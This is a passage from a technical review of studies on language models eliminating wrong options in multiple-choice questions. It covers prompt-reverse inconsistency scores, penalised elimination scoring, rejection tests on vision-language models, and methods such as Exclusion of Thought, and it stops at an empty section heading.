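Gui and Shen's way of counting damage also applies to a single multiple-choice question. Suppose exactly one of five options is correct. A system goes through them in random order, asking a model whether each is correct and skipping any whose answer follows from earlier ones, and the model makes one mistake.

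- If the mistake is a "no" to the correct option, the system ends up inferring that a distractor is correct, so two verdicts are wrong. This happens unless the correct option comes last, in which case four earlier "no" answers have already identified it. The average damage is 4/5 × 2 = 1.6 wrong verdicts.
- If the mistake is a "yes" to a particular distractor, two verdicts are again wrong, but only when that distractor comes before the correct option. That is true in half of the orders, so the average damage is 1.

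By this calculation, rejecting the correct option does more harm than accepting a wrong one, even though each starts as a single mistake. The calculation assumes that the two mistakes are equally likely, which may not be true of a real model.

### Asking for all the wrong options at once

When a model lists all the wrong options in a single reply instead of removing them in separate rounds, it sees all the options together and never has to choose from a set that no longer contains the correct one. Its list can still contradict its direct answer. To measure how much this happens, Ahn and Yin gave each model a question with its options and asked it either to "output the correct ones" or to "output the incorrect ones". They call disagreement between the two replies prompt-reverse inconsistency.

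Ahn and Yin used three datasets. MathQA has 2,985 mathematics questions with five options each. EquInfer has 1,049 questions in which the model must choose the right equation, out of four, for a passage in a scientific paper. MATH has 5,000 school competition problems but no options, so they had GPT-4 solve each problem several times and collected five distinct answers.

In one MathQA-style example, the task is to find the largest integer *n* for which 101 × *n*² is at most 10,000, with the options 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11. GPT-4 correctly chose C, which is 9. When Ahn and Yin asked it for the incorrect answers, it listed C, D and E. The list included its own correct answer and left out 7 and 8, which are incorrect because 9 is larger and also satisfies the inequality.

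Ahn and Yin score a pair of replies by comparing the model's direct answer with the options it did not list as incorrect, which they treat as its second set of correct answers. They compare the two sets using F1, a standard measure of overlap equal to twice the number of options the sets share, divided by the sum of their sizes. The inconsistency score is 1 − F1, so 0 means the sets are identical and 1 means they share nothing. In the GPT-4 example, the direct answer is {C} and the second set is {A, B}, so the score is 1.

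The table lists the average scores, multiplied by 100. Lower is better.

| Model | MATH | MathQA | EquInfer | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 38.7 | 38.6 | 42.7 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 58.4 | 51.3 | 70.8 | 60.2 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 67.8 | 63.6 | 74.8 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 61.2 | 76.6 | 72.9 |
| Falcon 40B | 71.8 | 68.7 | 83.4 | 74.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.1 | 84.1 | 80.5 | 79.6 |

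Random variation between runs cannot explain these scores. Ahn and Yin repeated the test five times, and the standard deviation of the scores was at most 0.8 for every model and dataset. Changing the prompt's wording had a larger effect. When they asked for the "appropriate" options instead of the "correct" ones, with a matching change to the reverse prompt, Mixtral's score on MathQA rose from 63.6 to 73.3. Most other scores changed less, and GPT-4 had the lowest score on every dataset with every wording.

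### What the inconsistency score measures

It would be easy to read GPT-4's mean of 40.0 as saying that it rejects its own answer on 40% of questions. The score does not have that meaning, because it also rises when the model leaves distractors off its list. Suppose that a question has five options and the model's direct answer is C:

| Options listed as incorrect | Options left over | Score | Has the model rejected C? |
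|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D, E | C | 0 | No |
| A, B, D | C, E | 0.33 | No |
| A, B | C, D, E | 0.50 | No |
| A | B, C, D, E | 0.60 | No |
| None | A, B, C, D, E | 0.67 | No |
| C, D, E | A, B | 1 | Yes |

A model that always named one distractor and never rejected its own answer would score an average of 60 on five-option questions, about the same as Qwen2.5's mean.

Ahn and Yin deliberately count omissions, treating any option the model leaves off its list as if the model had labelled it correct. This is a reasonable reading of a request for the incorrect options, which an incomplete list fails to follow. But stopping at A and B because the model is uncertain about D and E is a different kind of error from choosing C and then rejecting it. Someone who wants to rule out options safely may accept an incomplete list but cannot use one that contains the correct option.

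The averages still limit how often the two replies can contradict each other completely, with no option in common. With five options, a question without a complete contradiction scores at most 0.67, which happens when the model lists nothing. If the average score is *P* on a scale from 0 to 1, the share of questions with a complete contradiction must therefore be between 3*P* − 2 and *P*.

For Llama 3 8B on MathQA, these limits are 52% and 84%, so it must have failed in this way on most questions. For Llama 3.3 on MATH, the lower limit is 43%. The example with *n* shows that GPT-4 sometimes contradicts itself completely, but its average of 38.6 on MathQA is compatible with any rate of complete contradiction from 0% to 38.6%.

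Even these limits include failures unrelated to elimination. Two empty replies score 1, because an empty list of wrong options leaves every option in place, and an empty direct answer has none in common with them. Ahn and Yin intended the score to penalise empty replies, and they found that the open models often ignored formatting instructions or stopped before giving a valid answer. GPT-4 followed the instructions more closely, so some of its advantage over the other models may come from producing usable replies.

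Ahn and Yin grouped the MATH problems by number of options, from two to five, and found that GPT-4's score tended to rise with the number. They attribute this to the greater complexity of the task, but the scoring formula could also produce the rise. A model that correctly named exactly one distractor every time would score 0 with two options, 0.33 with three, 0.50 with four and 0.60 with five. GPT-4's score could therefore rise because it leaves more distractors out of longer lists, even if it rejects its own answer no more often.

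The score also does not depend on the answer key. If the correct answer is C but a model chooses B and lists A, C, D and E as incorrect, its two replies agree and it scores 0, although it has eliminated the correct option. If it chooses B and then lists only B as incorrect, it scores 1 without eliminating the correct option. On MATH, the described procedure does not guarantee that any of GPT-4's five answers was correct, so some questions may have no correct option to eliminate.

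Reversed questions can also produce misleading inconsistency scores when the scoring ignores the reversal, as happened in an earlier version of *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for model judges. That version included the question of whether a response contains factual errors, where "yes" is an unfavourable verdict, alongside questions where "yes" is favourable. The scoring gave "yes" the same meaning throughout, so a judge that answered both versions correctly appeared to contradict itself. Every judge had nearly the same rate of apparent contradiction, which showed that the fault lay in the benchmark. Ahn and Yin avoid this fault by converting the list of incorrect options into the set of remaining options before comparing it with the direct answer, and their scores vary widely between models.

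Ahn and Yin did measure accuracy against the answer key when they tested whether combining the two prompts could improve answers. Llama 3 performed reasonably well when they asked it for the correct options, but much worse when they relied only on its list of incorrect ones. This is better evidence of a weakness at elimination than the inconsistency score, since it cannot arise from two replies that agree on the same wrong answer, but it does not distinguish lists that include the correct option from lists that leave out some incorrect ones. A related weakness appears in *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exams, where every model scored lower on negatively phrased multiple-choice questions and the drop was especially large for reasoning models.

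An elimination test can separate the two errors by allowing incomplete lists and counting how often they include the correct option. The elimination prompt in *Check The Scoreboard* tells the model that it may eliminate any number of options, but that eliminating the correct answer reduces its score to zero. Unlike a simple request to list the incorrect options, this gives the model a reason to leave out any option it is unsure about.

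## Elimination scoring across 31 models and rejection in image questions

*Check The Scoreboard* reports how 31 models handled this prompt, far more than earlier studies tested. The models include GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and older, weaker ones such as Llama 3.1 and Command R. The most recent was released in December 2025.

Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks in a single run: ARC, MMLU (57 college subjects) and SuperGPQA (285 graduate subjects). The paper excludes Command R+ and the two GPT-OSS models from its SuperGPQA analyses because they were too slow on that benchmark under another of its scoring schemes, but its tables still list their elimination scores.

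The prompt requires the list of eliminated options first and an explanation afterwards. A model that doesn't reason before replying therefore commits to its list before writing any justification.

### When removing an option pays

The paper uses both elimination rules described earlier. Removing the correct option cancels the score under the plain rule and deducts a full point under the penalised rule.

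Suppose a model gives an option probability *p* of being correct. Under the penalised rule, a distractor earns 1/(*K* − 1) on a question with *K* options, so adding that option to the list changes the expected score by

(1 − *p*)/(*K* − 1) − *p*,

which is positive when *p* is below 1/*K*. With four options, it pays to remove anything that has less than a 25% chance of being correct.

The calibrated model from the earlier example gave its options probabilities of 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. It should remove the last three, which gives an expected score of 0.60, even though the correct option will be among them 30% of the time. Removing only the last option would reduce that risk to 5%, but it would also reduce the expected score to 0.27. A model that follows this rule perfectly will therefore sometimes remove the correct answer.

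Plain elimination scoring also rewards risk, but the threshold for eliminating an option falls as the list grows. If the list has *k* options and probability *S* of not including the correct one, adding an option with probability *p* of being correct raises the expected score when *p* is below *S*/(*k* + 1). With probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, the best list has the last two options. Adding a third would require a probability below 0.7/3 = 0.23, and the next option has 0.30. This shorter list still includes the correct option 30% of the time.

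Under the penalised rule, a guesser who removes options at random scores zero on average, however many they remove. Under the plain rule, the same guesser averages 1/3 by removing two of four options. Removing about half the options averages more than 0.25 however many options there are, so a plain elimination score of 0.25 is not evidence of knowledge.

The penalised prompt also differs slightly from its scoring. Under the rule in the prompt, a model gains one point for each distractor it removes and loses *K* points for removing the correct option, so removing an option is worthwhile only if its probability of being correct is below 1/(*K* + 1). With four options, a model that follows the prompt keeps any option above 20%, although removal is worthwhile up to 25% under the actual scoring. This makes models slightly too cautious, but only for options between the two thresholds.

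Raising the penalty for eliminating the correct answer can make the lists safer. If the penalty is *L* times the reward for eliminating a distractor, the threshold is 1/(1 + *L*), so discouraging removals with more than a 1% chance of error requires an *L* of 99. The penalised rule sets *L* at only 3 for a four-option question.

### Scores on the three benchmarks

The table gives direct-answering accuracy, the plain elimination score and the penalised elimination score, each multiplied by 100.

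| Model | ARC | MMLU | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.0 / 97.3 / 95.9 | 93.8 / 92.5 / 87.3 | 76.5 / 78.8 / 74.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.0 / 98.0 / 96.5 | 93.5 / 93.4 / 89.6 | 46.9 / 55.9 / 50.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.2 / 95.9 / 92.6 | 88.0 / 84.5 / 74.7 | 39.3 / 42.6 / 27.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.1 / 90.4 / 88.1 | 91.5 / 84.4 / 80.5 | 42.2 / 41.7 / 41.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96.7 / 85.1 / 79.1 | 86.7 / 70.3 / 57.2 | 36.4 / 31.4 / 19.7 |
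| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 96.7 / 96.1 / 93.7 | 90.3 / 87.6 / 78.8 | 54.9 / 50.0 / 48.4 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 96.4 / 88.7 / 82.1 | 86.1 / 73.1 / 58.7 | 52.5 / 45.7 / 37.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 86.3 / 85.7 / 81.9 | 68.9 / 65.2 / 56.0 | 23.2 / 31.8 / 23.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.5 / 14.2 / 42.1 | 75.4 / 14.2 / 31.9 | 20.8 / 20.0 / 18.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.4 / 68.4 / 56.0 | 62.8 / 53.7 / 31.8 | 18.6 / 20.4 / 8.0 |
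| Command R7B | 80.0 / 54.4 / 31.8 | 62.7 / 41.2 / 8.0 | 15.3 / 17.2 / 2.7 |

A model can always answer directly and then eliminate every other option. It then scores 1 when its answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, so its plain elimination score equals its direct accuracy. A model whose elimination score is lower than its direct accuracy would have done better with this method.

On ARC, 29 of the 31 models scored lower by elimination than by answering directly. Gemini 3 Pro scored the same both ways, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.2 points higher by elimination. On MMLU, 30 scored lower, and the exception, Kimi-K2 Thinking, scored 0.2 points higher. Some shortfalls, such as GPT-5's 0.7 points on ARC, are too small to matter in a single run of 1,000 questions. Others are much harder to dismiss, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's 7.7 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 11.6.

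On SuperGPQA, by contrast, 20 models scored higher at elimination than at direct answering. Its questions have more options, so uncertain models can earn partial credit for removing some of them, whereas direct answering gives no partial credit. The higher scores therefore don't mean that these models eliminate better on hard questions. Even with partial credit, the other 11 models scored below their direct accuracy. Five, all from the Llama 3.1 and Command R families, scored less than the 25 points that random removal can earn.

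The Qwen3 models give the clearest comparison, because the same sizes come in versions with and without a built-in reasoning stage. On ARC, the two 235B versions are almost equally accurate when they answer directly (96.7% and 96.4%), but at elimination the reasoning version scores 96.1 and the other 88.7. The 80B versions show the same pattern, with elimination scores of 94.8 and 90.1. Unlike the two-option experiments of 2023, this test lets a reasoning model work out the answer before it eliminates. The benefit is less clear on SuperGPQA, where the 80B reasoning version scored lower than its counterpart at both direct answering and elimination.

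Elimination also changes how models rank. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ties for first in direct answering on ARC but comes 18th at elimination. Across all the models, the rank correlation between the two tasks is 0.80, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Rewording the direct-answering prompt or shuffling the options changes the rankings less, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.96 respectively. *Check The Scoreboard* takes this as evidence that elimination measures a different ability. That is plausible, though accuracies on ARC are so close that small differences can move a model several places.

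### Caution or wrongful elimination

A model can lose points under plain elimination scoring by eliminating the correct option or by leaving distractors in place. On four-option questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could fall 7.7 points short by eliminating the correct option on an extra 7.7% of questions. It could also fall short by the same amount without eliminating any more correct options, if it left one distractor too many on 23% of questions.

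The published tables don't include the share of lists that contain the correct option, which would settle the matter. Neither elimination score can separate the two explanations by itself, but together they can set limits, provided that a model gives the same lists under both prompts.

Let *E* be the plain score, *P* the penalised score and *w* the rate of wrongful elimination. A list without the correct option earns the same under both rules. A list with it earns zero under the plain rule and *f* − 1 under the penalised one, where *f* is the fraction of distractors on the list. With *f* averaged over the wrongful lists,

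*E* − *P* = *w*(1 − *f*).

Since *f* can't be negative, *w* must be at least *E* − *P*. It also can't exceed 1 − *E*, because every wrongful list scores zero. These are the limits for ARC, with the error rate of direct answering for comparison:

| Model | Lowest possible wrongful elimination | Highest possible | Direct-answering errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.4% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
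| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3% | 9.6% | 1.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.0% | 14.9% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 2.4% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 6.6% | 11.3% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 31.6% | 19.6% |
| Command R7B | 22.6% | 45.6% | 20.0% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro eliminate the correct option about as rarely as they answer wrongly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B Instruct appear to eliminate it at least 1.8 times as often, so if the assumption holds, caution alone can't explain their low scores.

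However, the assumption is weak. The penalised prompt should make a model more careful, and a model that lists fewer options will get a lower penalised score even if it never removes a correct option. The lower limits would then be too high.

The assumption that the lists are identical is certainly false for Llama 3.1 70B. The penalised score can't exceed the plain one if the lists are identical, yet this model scored 42.1 with the penalty and 14.2 without it. The more likely explanation is that the scoring program couldn't read many of the model's replies, since greater caution would not explain an increase. The model also scored almost zero on ARC and MMLU when asked to spread probability over the options, although it answered 88.5% and 75.4% of the same questions correctly when asked directly.

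The paper finds that Llama 3.1 models hesitate to eliminate options, citing their low positions, including last place for the 70B model on ARC and MMLU. Those positions match the models' ranks by plain elimination score, but wrongful elimination and unreadable replies would lower that score as much as hesitation would. The paper also charts how many options each model eliminates, but if the scoring program treats an unreadable reply as an empty list, that reply would look like hesitation too.

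Comparing the benchmarks gives better evidence of caution. Models eliminate fewer options on harder questions, as both scoring rules encourage them to do when they are less certain.

*Check The Scoreboard* also checks whether a model eliminates the option it chose when answering directly. Within a family, larger models and those that reason before replying do this less often, with some exceptions among the GPT and Gemini models. A model that eliminates nothing always passes the check, so eliminating fewer options makes a model look more consistent. The weaker models are still less consistent, so reluctance to eliminate options can't fully explain their low scores. Each prompt was run once, however, so some of their inconsistencies will be random variation.

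### Rejecting three of four descriptions of an image

A test that prevents models from cautiously rejecting too few options would avoid this ambiguity. Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026), in *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, ran one on vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They told the models to reject three of four options and took the remaining one as the answer. Guessing is right 25% of the time, as in direct answering, and every wrong answer means the model eliminated the correct option.

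The questions show a photograph of a bird or a dog and ask which description fits it. One option might describe a bird with a black body and a bright yellow head. To test whether models prefer longer descriptions, Atabuzzaman and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each question in four versions. In two, the options have similar lengths, either all long or all short. In the other two, the correct option is noticeably shorter or longer than the distractors. The correct option stays in the same position in every version. Each version comes with and without the name of the species or breed in the options.

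They tried rejection on two small open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL 2.5-8B, using 1,000 bird images and 600 dog images. The table shows the percentage accuracy of direct answering, then of rejection.

| Model and images | Names given | All long | All short | Correct option shorter | Correct option longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, birds | no | 64.9 / 52.8 | 61.0 / 52.4 | 26.6 / 31.4 | 93.4 / 81.8 |
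| Qwen, birds | yes | 76.1 / 66.7 | 74.3 / 63.4 | 50.7 / 50.0 | 93.9 / 84.5 |
| Qwen, dogs | no | 62.8 / 54.2 | 58.5 / 53.8 | 33.2 / 41.5 | 90.8 / 73.5 |
| Qwen, dogs | yes | 76.3 / 69.8 | 78.0 / 70.2 | 58.8 / 60.2 | 93.3 / 89.7 |
| InternVL, birds | no | 62.5 / 56.8 | 57.1 / 49.8 | 37.8 / 33.1 | 88.3 / 82.9 |
| InternVL, birds | yes | 61.4 / 57.9 | 60.0 / 56.0 | 39.2 / 33.4 | 88.3 / 88.1 |
| InternVL, dogs | no | 57.5 / 54.0 | 58.0 / 56.3 | 38.2 / 32.7 | 79.7 / 76.7 |
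| InternVL, dogs | yes | 59.3 / 58.7 | 57.7 / 52.8 | 43.7 / 38.2 | 79.3 / 78.0 |

Rejection lowered accuracy in 29 of the 32 comparisons. When the options had similar lengths, Qwen lost an average of 8.6 points and InternVL 3.9. The replies were in the correct format, so misread answers are unlikely to have caused the drop. The models also gave reasons for their rejections, but Atabuzzaman and colleagues found that these tended to sound plausible without being based on the image or the text.

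Both models kept long options far more often than short ones. On bird questions without names, Qwen rejected the correct description 18.2% of the time when it was longer than the others and 68.6% of the time when it was shorter, which is close to the 75% expected from random rejection.

Atabuzzaman and colleagues conclude that rejection reinforces the preference for long options, but their figures support this for only one of the two models, InternVL. A simple measure of the preference is how much more accurate a model is when the correct option is longer than when it is shorter. For InternVL, rejection widened this gap by 2.5 to 5.6 points in three of four settings and left it almost unchanged in the fourth.

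For Qwen, the accuracy gap narrowed in all four settings, including from 57.7 to 32.0 points on dog questions without names. Much of this came from lower accuracy when the correct option was longer, which more random answers would also produce. But on the same dog questions, Qwen's accuracy rose from 33.2% to 41.5% when the correct option was shorter. More random answers would have pushed that figure towards 25%, so rejection seems to have reduced Qwen's preference for longer options while making it less accurate overall.

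Rejection did not use all the information the models had about short correct options. Atabuzzaman and colleagues also asked whether each description was correct, one at a time, and chose the one with the most probable "yes". With this method, Qwen correctly answered 62.8% of the bird questions whose correct option was shorter, twice as many as with rejection. When the correct option was longer, the method lowered Qwen's accuracy to 45.7%.

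An experiment by Atabuzzaman and colleagues shows what can happen after an elimination procedure removes the correct option. They removed it themselves and offered "none of the above" beside the three distractors. On bird questions with long descriptions and no names, Qwen chose "none of the above" 3.2% of the time and InternVL 17.7%, both below the 25% expected from guessing. On an easy set of dog questions, where the distractors came from unrelated subjects, both models chose it every time. The models can reject a full set of wrong options when all of them are obviously wrong, but that is rarely the case in the last rounds of an elimination.

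The rejection results come from two models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger models may do better. The preference for longer descriptions also appears in stronger systems when they answer directly. Without names, GPT-4o identified 92.8% of birds when the correct description was longer and 45.2% when it was shorter.

### Questions that ask for the exception

Other recent tests ask models for the one option that is false or doesn't fit. Guessing succeeds less often on these questions than in single elimination, because only one answer is acceptable. A model that picks any other option has called a true statement false.

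The negatively phrased law questions in *LEXam* are of this kind. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were among the models that did worse on them, and small models did about as well as guessing.

*A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) reports a similar drop for medical questions with words such as "except", "not" or "false". A system built on Qwen3-8B got 34.9% of them right, compared with 48.7% of the rest. In this system, a small trained component chooses an option using the language model's internal representation of the text, and the model itself doesn't reply, so the result can't show how well Qwen3-8B would follow a request to name a wrong option.

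*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tests advice on industrial maintenance and describes 22.6% of its 6,690 questions as elimination questions. Each describes a fault and asks which of several repair actions does not belong. The odd action comes from the rules for dissimilar faults, so a model may be able to spot it by topic without judging whether the other actions are suitable. The headline scores combine these questions with ordinary ones.

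A separate version of the benchmark inverts the conditions in a question so that the original answer becomes wrong. The best-performing model still chose that answer 63% of the time. This task differs from elimination, but the error resembles that of the small 2023 models, which tended to answer the ordinary question.

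## Methods in which elimination improves accuracy

Some methods raise accuracy by discarding options before a model gives its final answer. Most use score-based elimination, which doesn't require the model to generate text identifying the wrong options.

### Discarding the options below the average

Ma and Du ask the model each question twice. The first time, they score each option by the log-probability of its letter. The second time, they replace the options that scored below the average with placeholders and tell the model to ignore the placeholders.

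Suppose the first scores correspond to probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The average is 0.25, so the method eliminates the last two options. (Averaging the logarithms, as Ma and Du do, puts the cut-off at 0.22 and eliminates the same two.) If the second option is correct, direct answering gets the question wrong, but the correct option remains for the second pass. Rescaling the two remaining probabilities to 0.57 and 0.43 would still leave the wrong option ahead. The answer improves only if the model ranks the two options differently when given the shortened question.

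This happened with a question that defines "wajey" as a word for things that glow and asks which sentence best describes wajey grapes. The model at first preferred the option that they taste of Muscat, a kind of grape. The method discarded options about walnuts and worms, and the model then chose the correct answer, that wajey grapes are easy to pick at night. Choosing again from the remaining options can also turn a right answer into a wrong one, so accuracy can fall even though the method never eliminates the model's first choice.

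Ma and Du tested the method on FLAN-T5-XL, a model with 3 billion parameters. They used 100 questions from each of eight tasks and averaged the results over five random seeds. The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

| Task | Options | Direct answering | With elimination | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical Deduction | 5 | 39.8 | 53.6 | +13.8 |
| Conceptual Combinations | 4 | 60.2 | 72.2 | +12.0 |
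| Social IQa | 3 | 79.0 | 82.0 | +3.0 |
| Strange Stories | 4 | 74.0 | 76.6 | +2.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 87.2 | 89.2 | +2.0 |
| Symbol Interpretation | 5 | 25.4 | 25.2 | −0.2 |
| Disambiguation QA | 3 | 67.8 | 67.4 | −0.4 |
| ANLI | 3 | 57.8 | 55.0 | −2.8 |

Two tasks account for most of the improvement. On one of them, Logical Deduction, the direct-answering baseline was weak. The best alternative to elimination on that task was to score each option without showing the model the others, which reached 48.8%, 4.8 points below elimination.

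Ma and Du suspected that the method works best on logical reasoning, so they tested it on eight more tasks. Accuracy rose by 6.8 to 18.8 points on the four logical tasks and fell by 2.3 to 6.2 points on the four that depend on commonsense or social reasoning. Most of these tasks have very few questions. The gain of 18.8 points is six questions out of 32, and each loss is one to four questions, so the division between logical and other tasks is only suggestive.

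They also had GPT-3.5 choose among the options that FLAN-T5-XL had kept. This version of GPT-3.5 had been worse at naming wrong options than right ones in the two-option experiments. Its accuracy rose on eight of 12 tasks, but the two largest gains are hard to interpret. On Symbol Interpretation, it went from 2.0% to 19.4%, which is no better than guessing among five options. The first score is so far below chance that the scoring program probably failed to read most of the original replies. On a task about coloured objects, GPT-3.5 went from 4.8% to 50.4%, still below the 53.8% that the much smaller FLAN-T5-XL scored by answering directly.

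On Conceptual Combinations, elimination raised FLAN-T5-XL's accuracy by 12.0 points but lowered GPT-3.5's by 12.8 points. A likely reason is that FLAN-T5-XL's scores determined which options GPT-3.5 could choose from. A model that eliminates options by its own scores keeps its first choice, but FLAN-T5-XL could discard a correct answer that GPT-3.5 would have chosen. FLAN-T5-XL was weaker on this task, scoring 60.2% when answering directly, compared with 79.6% for GPT-3.5.

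The elimination step is fairly reliable. A variant that discards only the lowest-scoring option kept the correct one on an average of 91.9% of questions across the original eight tasks, compared with about 74% for random removal. Final accuracy was 68.7%, so on nearly a quarter of the questions the correct option remained but the model didn't choose it.

### Eliminating by letter

Zhu and colleagues found that score-based elimination can lower accuracy when a model favours certain letters. They tested it without a correction on arithmetic questions with correct answers spread randomly over the letters, and Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 65.1%. When they made A the correct answer to every question, elimination raised the model's accuracy from 92.9% to 98.9%. Elimination seems to have strengthened the model's preference for A.

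Their correction divides the probability of each letter by the model's general preference for that letter, which they estimate from a small set of other questions. Besides their stepwise method, they have a one-step version that deletes every option with a below-average log-probability and asks again. They tested both on six Gemma and Qwen models with 1,000 questions per dataset. These are the average accuracies, with the same letter correction applied to direct answering:

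| Dataset | Options | Direct answering | One-step elimination | Stepwise elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timedial | 3 | 84.4 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| Arithmetic | 7 | 69.6 | 75.9 | 76.1 |
| Abstract Narrative Understanding | 10 | 70.0 | 72.1 | 72.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 46.3 | 48.9 | 48.2 |

One-step elimination improved accuracy in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset and left it unchanged in the other. This is stronger evidence than Ma and Du's because the samples are larger and the gains are more consistent. The advantage persisted in a smaller test with one or ten worked examples in the prompt.

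Zhu and colleagues point out that the elimination step never discards a correct answer that the model would have chosen directly, so it introduces no new errors. This is true of the one-step version, but in the stepwise version the probabilities change after every deletion, so the model's original first choice can fall to last place in a later round. The stepwise version scored below direct answering in three of the 24 combinations.

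Zhu and colleagues also measured whether elimination makes the model more confident in the correct option. In tests of four models on Arithmetic and MMLU-Pro, the probability of the correct option typically rose on more than 70% of questions, and on 89.4% for Gemma-3-27B on Arithmetic. They take this as a sign that elimination removes noise. But deleting options redistributes their probability among the remaining ones, so the correct option's probability can rise without any improvement in the model's judgement. In the worked example, the second option goes from 0.30 to 0.43 through rescaling alone and still isn't chosen.

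The way an option is removed also affects accuracy. Zhu and colleagues repeated the test on two models and two datasets, replacing eliminated options with placeholders instead of deleting them. One-step elimination did worse than direct answering in three of the four cases with placeholders, but better in all four with deletion. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the models still gave some probability to the placeholders' letters. Ma and Du had found little difference between placeholders and deletion.

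### Exclusion of Thought

A third method, *Exclusion of Thought* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2025), defines the confidence that an option is wrong as one minus its probability of being the answer. An option with a probability of 0.10 is thus wrong with a confidence of 0.90. The order of exclusion therefore runs from the least to the most probable answer, although the method's name suggests that the model reasons about which options to reject.

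The method removes the least probable option and checks the gap between the two leading ones. If the gap is large enough, the leader is the answer. Otherwise the model sees the question again without the removed option, which keeps its attention away from options already judged wrong. The required gap θ grows as options disappear. With *n* of the original *N* options left, the new value is

θ + (0.85 − θ)(1 − *n*/*N*)².

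In the worked example, the two leading options are only 0.10 apart. If θ starts at 0.20, the method drops the last option, asks again with the remaining three, and raises the required gap to 0.24. Fu and colleagues chose the starting value for each dataset using 5% of its questions.

They tested six open models, including Llama 3 8B and Marco-o1, on MMLU-Pro, ARC, CommonsenseQA and two mathematics datasets, GSM8K-MC and AQuA. Accuracy rose in all 30 comparisons, by 0.16 to 4.20 points and by 1.6 on average. It also rose in all 45 comparisons in which they added the method to chain-of-thought prompts. (Their text mentions a gain of 6.84 points on AQuA, but the largest in their tables is 4.10.)

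As motivation, Fu and colleagues show that removing wrong options by hand greatly raises Llama 3 8B's accuracy. On GSM8K-MC, it rose from 35.6% with four options to 57.2% with two, but the accuracy expected from guessing also rises, from 25% to 50%. The model was 14% of the way from guessing to perfect accuracy both before and after the removal, so the whole improvement on this dataset could come from the higher chance of guessing correctly. On ARC, the same calculation gives 77% before and 83% after, which suggests a real but smaller benefit.

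A later test did not reproduce the gains. Ghasemi Madani, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Inclusion-of-Thoughts*, ran Exclusion of Thought on three other open models and seven datasets, without worked examples in the prompt. Compared with ordinary chain of thought, average accuracy fell from 75.4% to 71.9% for Olmo-2-7B and from 78.8% to 76.1% for Olmo-2-13B, and barely changed for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. All three models did worse on AQuA, where Fu and colleagues had found some of their most consistent gains. These results show that the benefit depends on the set-up, but they do not clearly refute the earlier findings, because the models and prompts differ and Ghasemi Madani and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method.

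Their own method also narrows the options without asking the model which are wrong. The model answers the question, then answers it again with its first choice replaced by "none of the options". If it chooses "none of the options", its first answer stands. Otherwise, it chooses between its two answers in a final round. Across four models, including GPT-4o mini, average accuracy was 1.0 to 2.9 points higher than with chain of thought. The method helped less on Social IQa, which has only three options.

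Such narrowing brought Olmo-2-7B only a small part of the possible benefit on CommonsenseQA. The model's first answer was correct on 74.5% of questions, and its two choices included the correct option on 89.2%. Its final accuracy was 76.6%, a net gain of 2.1 percentage points out of a possible 14.7.

### Asking the same models for the wrong option

Zhu and colleagues also tested the same models and questions, with the same letter correction, using a prompt that ended with "Incorrect Option:" instead of "Answer:". They then removed the options that the model rated most likely to be incorrect, either all those at or above the average at once or one at a time. This comparison best explains why these methods succeed where the earlier experiments failed. The table shows the percentage accuracy of each procedure, with the one-step version first and the stepwise second.

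| Model and dataset | Direct answering | Removing unlikely answers | Removing options named as incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, Arithmetic | 64.4 | 69.4 / 68.9 | 46.5 / 30.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Arithmetic | 79.0 | 85.3 / 86.0 | 64.7 / 40.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B, MMLU-Pro | 43.0 | 45.5 / 43.2 | 26.5 / 12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MMLU-Pro | 50.0 | 53.6 / 53.5 | 33.6 / 28.8 |

In every case, elimination improved accuracy when the model rated options as answers and reduced it when the model rated them as incorrect. With the latter method, Gemma scored 12.3% on MMLU-Pro, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. Zhu and colleagues read the letter probabilities directly, so misread replies can't explain the drop. Some of the distractors were also absurd, such as "house" and "Banana" in a sample prompt asking for 7741 times 3149.

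In this comparison, the words "Incorrect Option" were the model's only sign that the task had changed, and a fuller instruction might have produced better results. The comparison also covers only two models, neither of them recent. But it shows that the same model can rank the options well enough for score-based elimination to help and still do badly when asked which ones are wrong.

The two bodies of evidence are therefore compatible. Score-based elimination reuses the ranking from direct answering and improves accuracy by giving the model a second attempt with fewer options. This improvement isn't evidence that the model can correctly identify wrong options when asked to do so explicitly. When Atabuzzaman and colleagues required models to do this for questions about images, accuracy usually fell.

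### Accepting an answer only when both prompts support it

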